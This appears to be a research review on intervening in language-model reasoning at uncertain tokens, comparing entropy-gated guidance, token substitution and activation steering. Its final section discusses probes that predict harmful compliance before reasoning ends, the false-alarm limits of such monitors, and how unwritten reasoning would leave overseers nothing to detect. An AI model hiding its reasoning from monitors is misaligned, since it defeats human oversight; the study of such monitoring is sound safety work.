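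In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers replaced some of the activations for up to the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another run that favoured a different action, leaving the text unchanged. The model's action changed in 25.0% of pairs of runs, and in 20.8% it became the other run's action. In the other pairs, the rest of the context was evidently enough to preserve the original choice. The researchers caution that a failed swap does not prove the replaced activations irrelevant, because the swap covered only particular layers and parts of the activations.

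### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by applying pulses of equal strength and length to traces whose point of commitment they have located by resampling. They would first confirm that a pulse works better before that point than after it. Three more tests would each change one thing.

| Test | Basin | Too little text | Anchoring text |
|---|---|---|---|
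| Late pulse, but the model must write much more before answering | Still weak | Works | Still weak |
| Late pulse, with the forking phrase replaced by a neutral one | Still weak | Still weak | Works |
| Rewind to before the fork and apply the pulse there, but allow only as much further text as the late pulse had | Works | Still weak | Works |

Each explanation predicts different results, but a mixture is also possible, for example if replacing the phrase restores only half of the effect. In the lamp problem, the neutral phrase could be "so we now" instead of "so we add". The later arithmetic also points to addition, so it would need to be removed or made neutral too. Every test needs an unsteered control and a control steered with a random vector of the same size. Researchers should compare odds as well as probabilities, for the reason given above.

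The unsteered control is especially important after rewinding, because rewinding can help without any steering. In the lamp problem, deleting "add" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.52. Steering would have to multiply the odds of the right answer by about 14 to have the same effect with "add" still in place.

It is less clear how much the exact rewind point matters. *REWIND* (2026) tested this on 500 mathematics problems by having a model repeatedly rewrite the rest of its solution from a chosen point. The method finds a peak in uncertainty, then goes back to the place shortly before it where next-token entropy rose most. Accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 74.2% when the model rewrote from the peak itself. With the same number of extra attempts, a random point in the same stretch of text gave 75.2%, and a random boundary anywhere gave 73.2%. The advantage over a random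 nearby point is 12 problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

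## Is it enough to change only the uncertain tokens?

Changing only the uncertain tokens can give most of the benefit of changing all of them, but only if the replacements come from a better source than the model itself. The clearest test is in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). A small model answered 13% of mathematics problems correctly by itself. When a much larger model wrote the roughly 8% of tokens where the small one was most uncertain, as measured by entropy, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 78% when the larger model wrote everything.

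The experiments in this section change a model's output, by replacing tokens, adjusting their probabilities or inserting text. They leave its internal activations alone.

### What a fair test would compare

If a method intervenes at the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy and accuracy rises, intervening at any other 10% might have worked as well, or intervening at every token might have worked better. Ruling out these possibilities takes several comparisons.

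| Where the intervention happens | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Whether the intervention helps at all |
| Every position, at the same strength | Whether leaving some positions alone is an advantage |
| Every position, at a lower strength that gives the same total dose | Whether the selective version wins only because it does less |
| Random positions, at the same rate | Whether it matters which positions are chosen |
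| The first positions in the response, at the same rate | Whether the signal does more than find the beginning |
| Positions chosen by the signal | The method itself |
| Positions chosen with hindsight | How much a perfect detector could add |

For the hindsight comparison, researchers would resample a finished trace to find the tokens that determined its outcome, then go back and intervene there. If this works barely better than intervening where the signal indicates, a better detector is not worth building. If the intervention has little effect even at the tokens found in hindsight, it is too weak.

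A token is either replaced or not, so the intervention can't be weakened and spread over the whole response. The matched comparison instead replaces the same number of tokens at random positions, but this can be too easy to beat. Suppose two models prefer different tokens at 2% of positions, which is 8 tokens in a 400-token response. If the second model takes over at a random 5% of positions, it writes 20 tokens, but on average only 0.4 of them fall where the models differ, so the text hardly changes. A stricter test would also match the number of tokens that actually change.

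### Adjusting the probabilities

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested a method called Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which acts only when next-token entropy exceeds a threshold. At such a token, the program runs the model on the text so far, and again with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added at the end. It then shifts the probabilities away from those in the second run:

ln P_new = ω ln P + (1 − ω) ln P_error

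followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here ω sets the strength. At ω = 1 nothing changes, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. This is a form of classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation.

In the lamp problem, if "OUTPUT ERROR" lowered the probability of "divide" from 0.52 to 0.40, guidance would raise it to 0.58.

Guidance rarely changes a confident choice. At ω = 1.5, it reverses the order of two tokens only if the more likely token's odds in the error run exceed the cube of its ordinary odds. If that token leads 55% to 45%, its probability in the error run must exceed about 65% for the order to reverse. If it leads 98% to 2%, that probability must exceed 99.999%. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues guided every token, most stayed the same, and those that changed mainly had high entropy.

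The table shows average scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. The threshold is 0.5 for all five models, rather than the best value for each.

| Model | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens only | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 22% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 31% |
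| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31% |

Selective guidance did better than ordinary guidance in every model, but the two methods differ in more than which tokens they change. Ordinary guidance replaces the question with the negative phrase, while selective guidance keeps the question and adds the phrase at the end. They also apply different amounts of guidance. To match the selective amount in Qwen3-32B, guidance at every token would need an ω of about 1.16. The study didn't test that setting, and it didn't compare selective guidance with guidance at random positions.

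A cleaner comparison used Qwen3-8B on AIME competition problems. Accuracy was 73.8% without guidance, 78.3% with guidance only on tokens with entropy above 1.5, and 71.7% with guidance only on the other tokens. Each condition had 240 answers, from 30 problems attempted eight times each, so the gain over no guidance was 11 correct answers, which could easily be chance. The threshold of 1.5 was also the best of five for this model, though all five beat no guidance. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, a threshold of 0.5, which did best in the table, lowered AIME accuracy from 54.2% to 51.7%.

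Part of the benefit may come from breaking repetitive loops rather than from steering the model away from errors. Greedy decoding made DeepSeek-R1-7B repeat itself on graduate-level science questions, and guidance raised its score on them from 29% to 52%. Almost any disturbance might break a loop. Meaningless additions such as "apple" also gave better results than no guidance, although "OUTPUT ERROR" worked better.

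The saving in computation is easier to establish. Running Qwen3-14B on five benchmarks took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 with guidance at every token and 5,289 with guidance only at uncertain tokens.

### Inserting a phrase at an uncertain step

*Test-time Prompt Intervention* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reducing the time reasoning models spend rechecking their work. A program measures the entropy of the first token in each new paragraph of reasoning. If the entropy exceeds 0.3, the model drafts the next step three times: once freely, once starting with "Okay, moving on", and once starting with "So, putting it all together". The program keeps the draft with the best score, which combines the model's confidence in the text with how much its predictions change across its later layers. The researchers treat a large change as a sign of deeper reasoning.

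They also tested the method without the entropy rule, so the model wrote three drafts at every step. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Length compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.5% | 100% |
| Drafts at uncertain steps | 75.8% | 50% |
| Drafts at every step | 75.4% | 48% |
| Drafts at uncertain steps, without the depth score | 74.4% | 51% |

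Intervening at every step shortened the reasoning slightly more than following the entropy rule did, so the rule is not why responses became shorter. The rule added only 0.4 points of accuracy, while the depth score added 1.4, so how the program chose among the drafts mattered more than when it requested them.

The rule selected 52% of steps on the science questions and 44% on one of the mathematics sets. The study did not test intervening on a random half of the steps, which would have been the natural comparison. As with guidance, intervening on fewer steps mainly reduces computation, because the program generates and discards two drafts at each intervention. Even with the rule, the model generated 90% as many tokens as usual on the mathematics set, although the responses it kept were only 58% as long.

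### Borrowing tokens from a trained version of the same model

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct final answers. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after such training, using greedy decoding on 500 mathematics problems. At each token of the original model's response, they checked which token the trained version would have chosen.

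The two versions preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained version's choice was nearly always among the untrained model's five most likely tokens. Entropy was 8 to 13 times as high where the two disagreed as where they agreed.

The researchers then let the untrained model write, but substituted the trained version's token wherever the two differed. Under greedy decoding, this necessarily reproduces the trained model's text, so accuracy matched exactly. The informative result is that few substitutions were needed.

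They also inserted a random token from the untrained model's top 20 at the same positions. That did no better than leaving the text alone, and often did worse. This control shows that the replacement has to be good, but it doesn't test whether the position matters, because the positions stayed the same.

They tested entropy by substituting the trained model's token wherever the untrained model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without first checking whether the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair of models, came close in another, and recovered much of the gain in the other two. Entropy can therefore be used to choose which tokens to substitute without knowing where the models disagree. But the test didn't include substitutions at random positions at the same rate, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on entropy.

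### Borrowing tokens from a larger model

Shen and colleagues did include random and early positions. The small model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning. The larger model was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model about 13 times as large. At each selected position, the larger model wrote one token, then the small model continued.

They selected positions in two main ways. One used disagreement between the models,

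s = −Σ p_small ln p_large

summed over the possible next tokens. This is high when the small model favours tokens that the larger one considers unlikely. The other used only the small model's entropy. Accuracy is the average over six sets of mathematics problems.

| How positions were selected | Share written by the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% |
| Random | 10% | 17.7% |
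| Start of the response | 10% | 20.9% |
| Random | 25% | 26.4% |
| Start of the response | 25% | 25.7% |
| High disagreement | 4% | 29.1% |
| High disagreement | 13% | 52.4% |
| High entropy | 8% | 65.8% |
| High entropy | 20% | 71.3% |
| Every position | 100% | 78.1% |

The gap between changing high-entropy tokens (8% of tokens) and changing random ones (10%) is 48 percentage points, far too large to be explained by the small difference in the share of tokens changed. This is the strongest evidence here that uncertainty is a useful guide to where to intervene. Shen and colleagues propose entropy as a substitute for disagreement that takes less compute, since the larger model doesn't have to run at every token. Entropy also worked better in their results, though it is not clear why.

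Random positions may be too easy to beat, for the reason given above. The early positions have a different weakness, which is that the small model had to finish alone after the opening. In the paper's worked example, it fell into a repeating loop when it ran without help. An entropy rule can bring the larger model back whenever the small one gets into difficulty. The comparison therefore shows that help throughout a response is better than help only at the start, but a simpler rule might also provide help throughout.

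One such rule would hand over the first word of every sentence. High-entropy tokens are often connecting words, and in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) they often appeared near clause boundaries. A rule based on punctuation would select many of the same positions without measuring uncertainty.

When the helper was no larger than the model it helped, it had to take over at more tokens to provide a similar benefit. With two Llama-based models of 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 12.0% when the helper took over at 3% of tokens, chosen by disagreement. It rose to 55.4% when the helper took over at 20% of tokens, compared with 64.8% for the helper alone.

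### Finding the place is half the job

Locating a fork is useless without knowing which way to go. In the lamp problem, the probability of the right answer is 0.93 after "divide" and 0.07 after "add". If the program lets some other source choose, and that source picks "divide" with probability g, the chance of a right answer becomes

0.07 + 0.86g

The model already picks "divide" 52% of the time. A source that is right 90% of the time raises the chance of success from 52% to 84%, but choosing by coin toss lowers it to 50%. Entropy helps find places where the choice could matter, and g depends entirely on the source.

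Shen and colleagues took replacement tokens from a larger model that solved 78% of the problems on its own. Of the replaced tokens they could classify, a third were planning words such as "first" or "wait", compared with 2% in the small model's ordinary text. The other two-thirds were numbers, operators and other mathematical notation, so the larger model may have done some of the calculation as well as guiding the strategy.

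The phrase-insertion experiment relied on people to choose the phrases and a scoring rule to choose among the drafts. Minimal Test-Time Intervention comes closest to working without outside help, since it uses only the model and a two-word prompt. With the threshold at 0.5, it improved four of the five models by between 1 and 3.5 points; the fifth was the model that had been repeating itself.

The better source can also come from training. Akgül and colleagues had models answer the same problems many times, then trained a small add-on to favour the high-entropy choices that led to right answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones. With only 50 problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six benchmarks from 35% to 47%. Two versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 41% and 49%. Training the add-on required the correct answers but no stronger model. The researchers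 did not compare it with the same training at random tokens, so the result gives little evidence of how much selecting high-entropy tokens contributed.

### Confident mistakes

An entropy threshold can miss important choices. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so the threshold of 1.2 would miss the fork in the lamp problem. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also catch many more choices between synonyms.

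Mistakes that the model makes confidently are harder to catch. Yang, Si and colleagues argue that intervening when entropy is low is pointless or harmful, because the model already strongly favors one next move, which is probably the best one. They define the value of an intervention as the expected result with the forced move minus the expected result without it. Their argument holds only if the move the model favors is a good one.

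Changing only the uncertain tokens is not enough in the lamp problem. Just after "which is 12", the model is almost certain to write "and", but forcing the unlikely "wait" would raise the chance of the right answer from about 0.04 to 0.80. That gain of 0.76 is nearly twice the 0.41 from forcing "divide" at the fork. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best place to intervene can be one where the next token is almost certain.

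Training also changes some confident choices. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that a training method with loose limits on change altered both high-entropy (uncertain) and low-entropy (confident) tokens, while a more conservative method mostly altered uncertain ones. Two of Akgül and colleagues' four pairs used models from the project with the more conservative method, which may partly explain why entropy worked so well for them.

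Studies of other interventions also suggest that confident tokens can matter. In *TIP* (2026), a small model learned from a larger model's judgement of its text. Training on only the more uncertain half of the tokens matched or beat training on all of them in most tests. Training on a smaller share often did worse than training on all of them, which suggests that some of the discarded confident tokens held useful corrections. *ReSET* (2026) studied models that store their numbers in a compact four-bit format. Lowering the sampling temperature at confident, low-entropy tokens consistently improved accuracy, while changing it at high-entropy tokens did little. This may be because rounding errors occasionally lead to a wrong token where the choice should have been obvious.

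Researchers also disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in its review of attempts to shorten reasoning by deleting tokens or steps according to their entropy. Some studies found that deleting high-entropy text ruined accuracy, while others found that it could improve accuracy.

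### Acting at the fork leaves no time for a warning

High entropy at a token means that a choice is already under way. A program can still intervene before sampling the token, but it has at most one token of lead time.

None of the four main experiments tested whether autocorrelation or variance rises before commitment, or whether recovery from small disturbances slows. Shen and colleagues averaged their disagreement score over the preceding tokens, but only to check that the current value stood out. An entropy rule could work even if these ecological warning signals never appeared in text.

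Changing only the uncertain tokens could also make early warnings unnecessary. If a program can replace "add" with "divide" as the model chooses the word, a warning fifty tokens earlier doesn't help. Advance warning matters more when the response is slow, for example when a person has to read the reasoning before deciding what to do, or when an intervention takes several tokens to have an effect.

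## Does activation steering at chosen moments beat steering throughout?

Steering a few tokens often works better than steering all of them, because it changes the target behaviour almost as much and does less damage to the model's other abilities. Steering at the start seems to have a large effect given how few tokens are steered. But there is no good evidence yet that a detector picks better moments than chance. In what appears to be the only experiment to compare detector-chosen and random moments at the same steering rate, using the detector did not improve accuracy and saved fewer tokens.

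Most studies can't separate these three findings. Steering only the first five tokens means steering both less and earlier, and a detector that switches steering off half the time also halves the total amount of steering.

### Steering less

The simplest way to steer less is to choose at random, at each token, whether to steer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, aiming to make text from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. The steering vector combined sparse autoencoder features that were more active in text with the target quality than in neutral text.

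Steering half of the tokens in Llama preserved more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering every token. Steering for emotions required a larger share of tokens, with over 75% of the gain preserved when 70% were steered. In Gemma, repetition and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

Switching steering off at a randomly chosen half of the tokens kept 95% of the effect, so a detector that also skips half of the tokens must keep more than that to show that its choice of tokens helps.

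The main comparison held the strength fixed, so it doesn't show whether steering every token at half the strength would have worked as well as steering only the chosen ones. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. We would expect this if the total amount of steering matters more than which tokens receive it.

Extra steering is especially harmful when the steering direction is useless. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a version of the number puzzle Countdown in which the model must combine some of six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it could write 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out every step and marks each time it backtracks, so the researchers knew after each step whether the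 target was still reachable.

A probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with increasing accuracy over the trace, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then built steering directions from the probe, from differences between average activations, and by directly optimising a vector to make right answers more likely. None of them reliably helped. When the researchers steered attention heads on 256 problems, the best setting corrected five wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

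They also compared three steering frequencies on 512 problems: once before the first calculation, before every calculation, and at further points as well. More frequent steering changed more answers, and most of the additional changes made answers worse. When a model is usually right, most of the answers that steering could change are correct, so steering in an unhelpful direction would have this effect at almost any moment. The experiment is good evidence that damage grows with the amount of steering, but it can't show whether timing matters, because the directions did not reliably help at any time.

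The best supported of the three conclusions is therefore that less steering does less damage. It is still uncertain whether steering fewer tokens is better than steering all of them more gently.

### Steering early

Another option is to start strongly and fade out. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this with a single feature associated with step-by-step reasoning, in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The strength at generated token t, counting from zero, was

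αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where α is the starting strength, and ω and k set how fast it falls. On school mathematics, Xie started at 400 to 600, and the strength fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Constant steering often made the model repeat one word, such as "Since", over and over. Xie reports that the fading version was more stable and produced step-by-step solutions.

Steering that fades this fast is close to steering a single token. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strengths for the first four tokens are 600, 75, 22 and 9. The strengths over all tokens sum to a total dose of about 720, and the first token receives 83% of it. Holding the strength at 600 for 200 tokens would give a dose of 120,000. A fairer comparison would spread the same 720 evenly over the 200 tokens, at 3.6 per token.

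Some behaviours seem to suit constant steering. Xie kept the steering strength constant for instructions such as writing only in lower case, which every word has to follow. Steering with a difference-of-means vector produced compliant text in 95.6% of cases, even though the prompt did not contain the instruction.

Zhu and Zhu ran the broadest test of early steering, using a method they call Prefix Steering. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text. The steering directions were differences between average activations at the last token of the prompt. They either added the direction to the activation or rotated the activation toward it, at one position, at five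 positions, or throughout the response.

For each schedule, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a general test. This comparison is fairer than one with a fixed strength because full steering could use a lower strength. Steering only one or five positions often kept much of the control and preserved more capability, although full steering sometimes achieved more control. But the only strengths available for adding the direction were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical size of an activation, so the best strength for full steering may have fallen between two of them.

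A plain written instruction also worked well for positive tone, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers.

One reason a single token can be enough is that later tokens keep reading it. Suppose an attention head gives token i a weight aᵢ. If the weights stay the same, adding a vector at strength λ to a set of tokens has the same effect on the head's output as adding it to token j alone at strength

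β = λ × (Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum runs over the whole set. Suppose the set has 128 tokens and λ is 0.1. If all of them get equal attention, β is 12.8, and concentrating the steering saves nothing. If token j gets ten times as much attention as each of the others, β is only 0.1 × 137/10, or about 1.4.

Multiplying steering strength by the number of steered places therefore gives only a rough measure of dose. This is consistent with the very different strengths used in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*.

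Zhu and Zhu show that a short early intervention can be enough. They did not try steering for the same short span later in the response or at random positions, so their results do not show that the early position was responsible. They also took the steering direction from the position where they began steering, which may have favoured that position. He and colleagues provide better evidence on whether position matters, because they moved a single pulse of steering to different positions, though they used very short answers.

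Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, which had a smaller effect than steering random tokens. For fear in Llama, random steering produced about twice the gain of the 32-token window. This may not be evidence against early steering, because the doses were very different. At a nominal rate of one half, the random schedule steered about half of the tokens in every text, while the window schedule steered only the window in half of the texts and left the rest unsteered.

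Early steering therefore has moderate support, mostly for tone, format and whether the model reasons in steps. Prefix Steering uses no warning signal. It acts at the same position every time, before the model has written anything, so its success doesn't show whether commitment can be detected.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared steering a short prefix with two methods that adjust the strength according to the model's state. One steers harder when a probe finds less of the target behaviour, and the other when steering would change the next-token probabilities more. Each achieved more control than a short prefix in some settings, but neither consistently improved control and capability together. The comparison did not match doses, so it is only weak evidence against using such signals to set the strength.

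### Letting a probe decide when to hold back

Many methods use a signal to control steering. *GAPS* (2026) lists several, including one that steers only when the activations align with a chosen condition and another that scales the steering by a probe's output. Vitenko compared steering timed by such a signal with steering at random moments at the same rate.

Vitenko built the steering vector that VERS uses to reduce rechecking with two models, one to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. Vitenko edited the descriptions at 35 places where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, so that they predicted the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the original and edited descriptions.

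Adding this vector at every paragraph break after token 256 shortened responses to grade-school problems by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On 128 competition problems, it shortened responses by 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Random vectors of the same size, tested on easier problems, did not shorten responses. Accuracy may have fallen because hard problems need some of the checks that steering removes.

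To find out which checks were useful, Vitenko made the model state an answer before and after each of 43,539 episodes of doubt in 1,000 unsteered responses.

| Answer before and after the check | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right both times | 41.4% |
| Wrong both times | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |

A probe trained on the activations at paragraph breaks predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to start a useful check, meaning one that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Vitenko then used the probe to decide when to pause steering. Whenever it predicted a useful check, the program did not steer at that paragraph break or the next three. In the comparison condition, the program also skipped blocks of four breaks, but the blocks started at random points. The model answered the same 400 difficult mathematics problems four times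 under each condition.

| | Random skipping | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks left unsteered | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy | 87.75% | 86.75% |
| Tokens saved | 29.5% | 20.1% |
| Useful checks per response | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Redundant checks per response | 2.9 | 7.6 |

The difference in length is unlikely to be chance, but the difference in accuracy easily could be, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6 points. The gate preserved twice as many useful checks, so in one sense the probe did find better moments. But it also preserved 2.6 times as many redundant checks, because a whole run of doubt could continue each time the gate did not steer.

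Much of this is because useful checks were rare, following only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. On unsteered traces, the gate fired at 10% of breaks and caught 37% of those before a useful check, which is far better than chance. Yet these figures imply that only about one alarm in 50 came before a useful check. The AUROC of 0.84 doesn't reflect this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

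This is the cleanest control among these studies, though the match is imperfect. Both versions left the same share of breaks unsteered, but the gated responses were about 13% longer, so they probably received somewhat more steering in total. The test also used the probe only to withhold steering, and it covered only one behaviour in one small model.

Vitenko also tested steering that began when the model's answer appeared to have settled. The program prompted the model for its current answer at each paragraph break and treated the answer as settled once four in a row agreed. It then continued from the same text in different ways.

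| After the answer settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Return that answer | 39.5% | None |
| Stop reasoning and write an answer | 49.4% | None |
| Continue normally | 53.2% | 2,388 tokens |
| Continue with steering | 53.0% | 588 tokens |

The model evidently had not committed to an answer after four matching ones, because letting it continue raised accuracy by almost 14 points. Steering from that point removed three-quarters of the remaining reasoning with no clear loss of accuracy. But on nearly the same questions, steering from token 256 onward also caused no clear loss (a change of −0.4 points). These results provide no evidence that waiting for the answer to settle was better than a fixed delay.

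A probe may also be unable to identify the cases where steering would help. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 questions, and none clearly improved accuracy. The correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering was −0.002. However, since steering had no clear benefit overall, there may have been few cases for any probe to identify.

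### Intervening when the activations jump

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) report better results for a method called STARS in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. STARS monitors activations but intervenes by inserting text, so it is not strictly activation steering. The researchers tested it on Qwen3-4B and two distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

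1. At each token, the program measures how far the activation has moved since the previous token, relative to its previous size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a movement of more than about 1.5 times that size counts as a spike.
2. It checks whether the movement reverses the previous one, meaning that the cosine similarity between them is below −0.2. In a calibration sample, about a fifth of spikes qualified.
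3. It compares the activation with those it stored at earlier reversals. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.9, it treats the reasoning as a loop.
4. It inserts a sentence saying that the reasoning is looping and suggesting a simpler approach. If there is no loop, it inserts one suggesting that the model check its new direction.

This trigger would tend to fire less often as a system approaches a classical tipping point, which makes it almost the opposite of a test for critical slowing down. In the recovery formula for a stable state with lag-1 autocorrelation a, the correlation between one movement and the next is −(1 − a)/2. As recovery slows, a rises and sharp reversals become less common. The correlation is −0.32 when a is 0.37 and −0.05 when a is 0.90.

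Accuracy was higher with STARS than without it in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Lee and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 52 mathematics problems with an unusual added condition, each attempted five times.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.1% |
| Stop reasoning at a spike if the next token is near certain | 33.1% |
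| Insert only the description of the model's state | 50.4% |
| Insert only the advice | 51.2% |
| Respond to reversals without checking for loops | 53.5% |
| Exchange the two sentences | 53.8% |
| Full method | 54.6% |

Stopping at a spike was clearly harmful, so the benefit doesn't come from just shortening the reasoning. The diagnosis seems to matter little on these problems. Using the wrong sentence led to two fewer correct answers out of 260, and ignoring loops led to three fewer. Loop detection looked more useful on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 43.3% with it and 38.7% without it, a difference of seven answers out of 150.

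None of these versions inserted the same sentences at random times or regular intervals, so the ablations can't rule out that telling a model to pause and look for a simpler approach helps at many moments.

The choice of thresholds may also have inflated the results. Lee and colleagues tried nine combinations on two of the benchmarks they report, and the one they chose scored highest on both. Averaged over all nine, accuracy on the problems with an added condition was 52.6%, still well above 48.1%. On AIME 2024, the chosen combination reached 55.3%, but the average was 52.7%, slightly below the 53.3% without intervention.

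In one case, a fixed instruction at the start did better than STARS. Lee and colleagues told the models that the problem contained an unusual condition and not to overinterpret it. This raised Qwen3-4B from 56.5% to 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for STARS, but did not help the 7-billion-parameter model. Which approach works better seems to depend on whether a model misreads the question at the start or goes wrong later.

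### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Models | Intervention and schedule | Compared with | Result | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 2B | Toxicity or emotion features, at random tokens | Every token | Half the tokens kept over 95% of Llama's reduction in toxicity | Every token at half strength |
| Nwadike and colleagues | 3-million-parameter puzzle solver | Correctness directions, once or repeatedly | Unsteered answers | More steering mainly added worse answers | A direction that helps |
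| Xie | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Reasoning feature, strong at first and then fading | Constant strength | More stable text | The same dose spread evenly |
| Zhu and Zhu | Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, OLMo 3 7B and 32B | Behaviour or format direction, at the first one or five positions | Every token, fading and adaptive strengths | Often much of the control, with less loss of capability | The same span later or at random |
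| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | Direction against rechecking, withheld when a probe predicts a useful check | Random skipping at the same rate | No gain in accuracy, fewer tokens saved | Breaks chosen with hindsight |
| Lee and colleagues | Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-4B | Inserted sentences, after a spike and reversal | No intervention, early stopping, a fixed instruction | Higher accuracy in 16 of 18 cases | The same sentences at random times |

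The third conclusion, that a signal picks better moments than chance, has the weakest support. The studies with positive results didn't compare signal-timed steering with steering at random moments. The one study that did found no benefit from using the signal, though a better signal might still help.

### How much could a better detector add?

Timing matters for a single steering pulse. In a separate test, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at one paragraph break, at a quarter of the usual relative strength. Before a paragraph that would have begun with "Wait", steering toward the next step reduced the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1%. Before an ordinary paragraph, the steering vector and a random vector both reduced the share from 8.8% to 6.5%.

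Steering at every paragraph break therefore has an uneven effect, because it affects doubt little where doubt was already unlikely. A detector that only predicted doubt would mainly avoid unnecessary steering. To improve accuracy, it would have to recognise which doubts are worth keeping, a harder task at which the probe gate failed.

The possible gain from gating is also limited. On another 400 problems of the same difficulty, steering at every break lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. If the loss of useful checks caused the whole drop, a perfect gate could recover only about 3 points. The experiment with the probe gate had a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Detecting a 1-point improvement reliably would take about 2,200 problems instead of 400, with four attempts at each.

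## Do the results carry over from wrong answers to unsafe behaviour?

The results carry over only in part. Before a model has finished reasoning, a probe can predict better than chance whether it will comply with a harmful request, and one small edit near the start of the reasoning can turn compliance into refusal. But unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary use, so even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Interventions on agents often ruin runs that were going well. The closest thing to a test for critical slowing down before unsafe behaviour is the small study of long dialogues, which found no spike in variance.

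### Predicting a harmful reply

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave reasoning models requests they should refuse, such as how to smuggle drugs. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model reply at that point, and had an automated judge label the reply safe or unsafe. A probe then predicted the label from the activations at the end of the last sentence.

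On complete reasoning chains of up to 500 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted whether replies would be safe with an F1 score of 69. F1 combines the share of "safe" predictions that were right with the share of safe replies that were correctly identified. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the text instead, scored 52. Text can mislead because a model may write that a request is illegal and then comply anyway.

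On longer chains, the probe's score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe needs about half of the chain to predict reliably. Probes that had seen 30 to 40 sentences scored 50 to 60 when predicting the reply 50 sentences later, but those that had seen five or fewer scored only 35 to 40. That is very weak, because labelling every reply "safe" would score 43 if 27% of replies are safe, as in the shorter chains. All of the requests were harmful, so the study doesn't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm on ordinary ones.

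The advantage of activations over text would matter more if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. An overseer couldn't detect an unwritten decision from signals such as backtracking words, and would have no sentence to rewind to.

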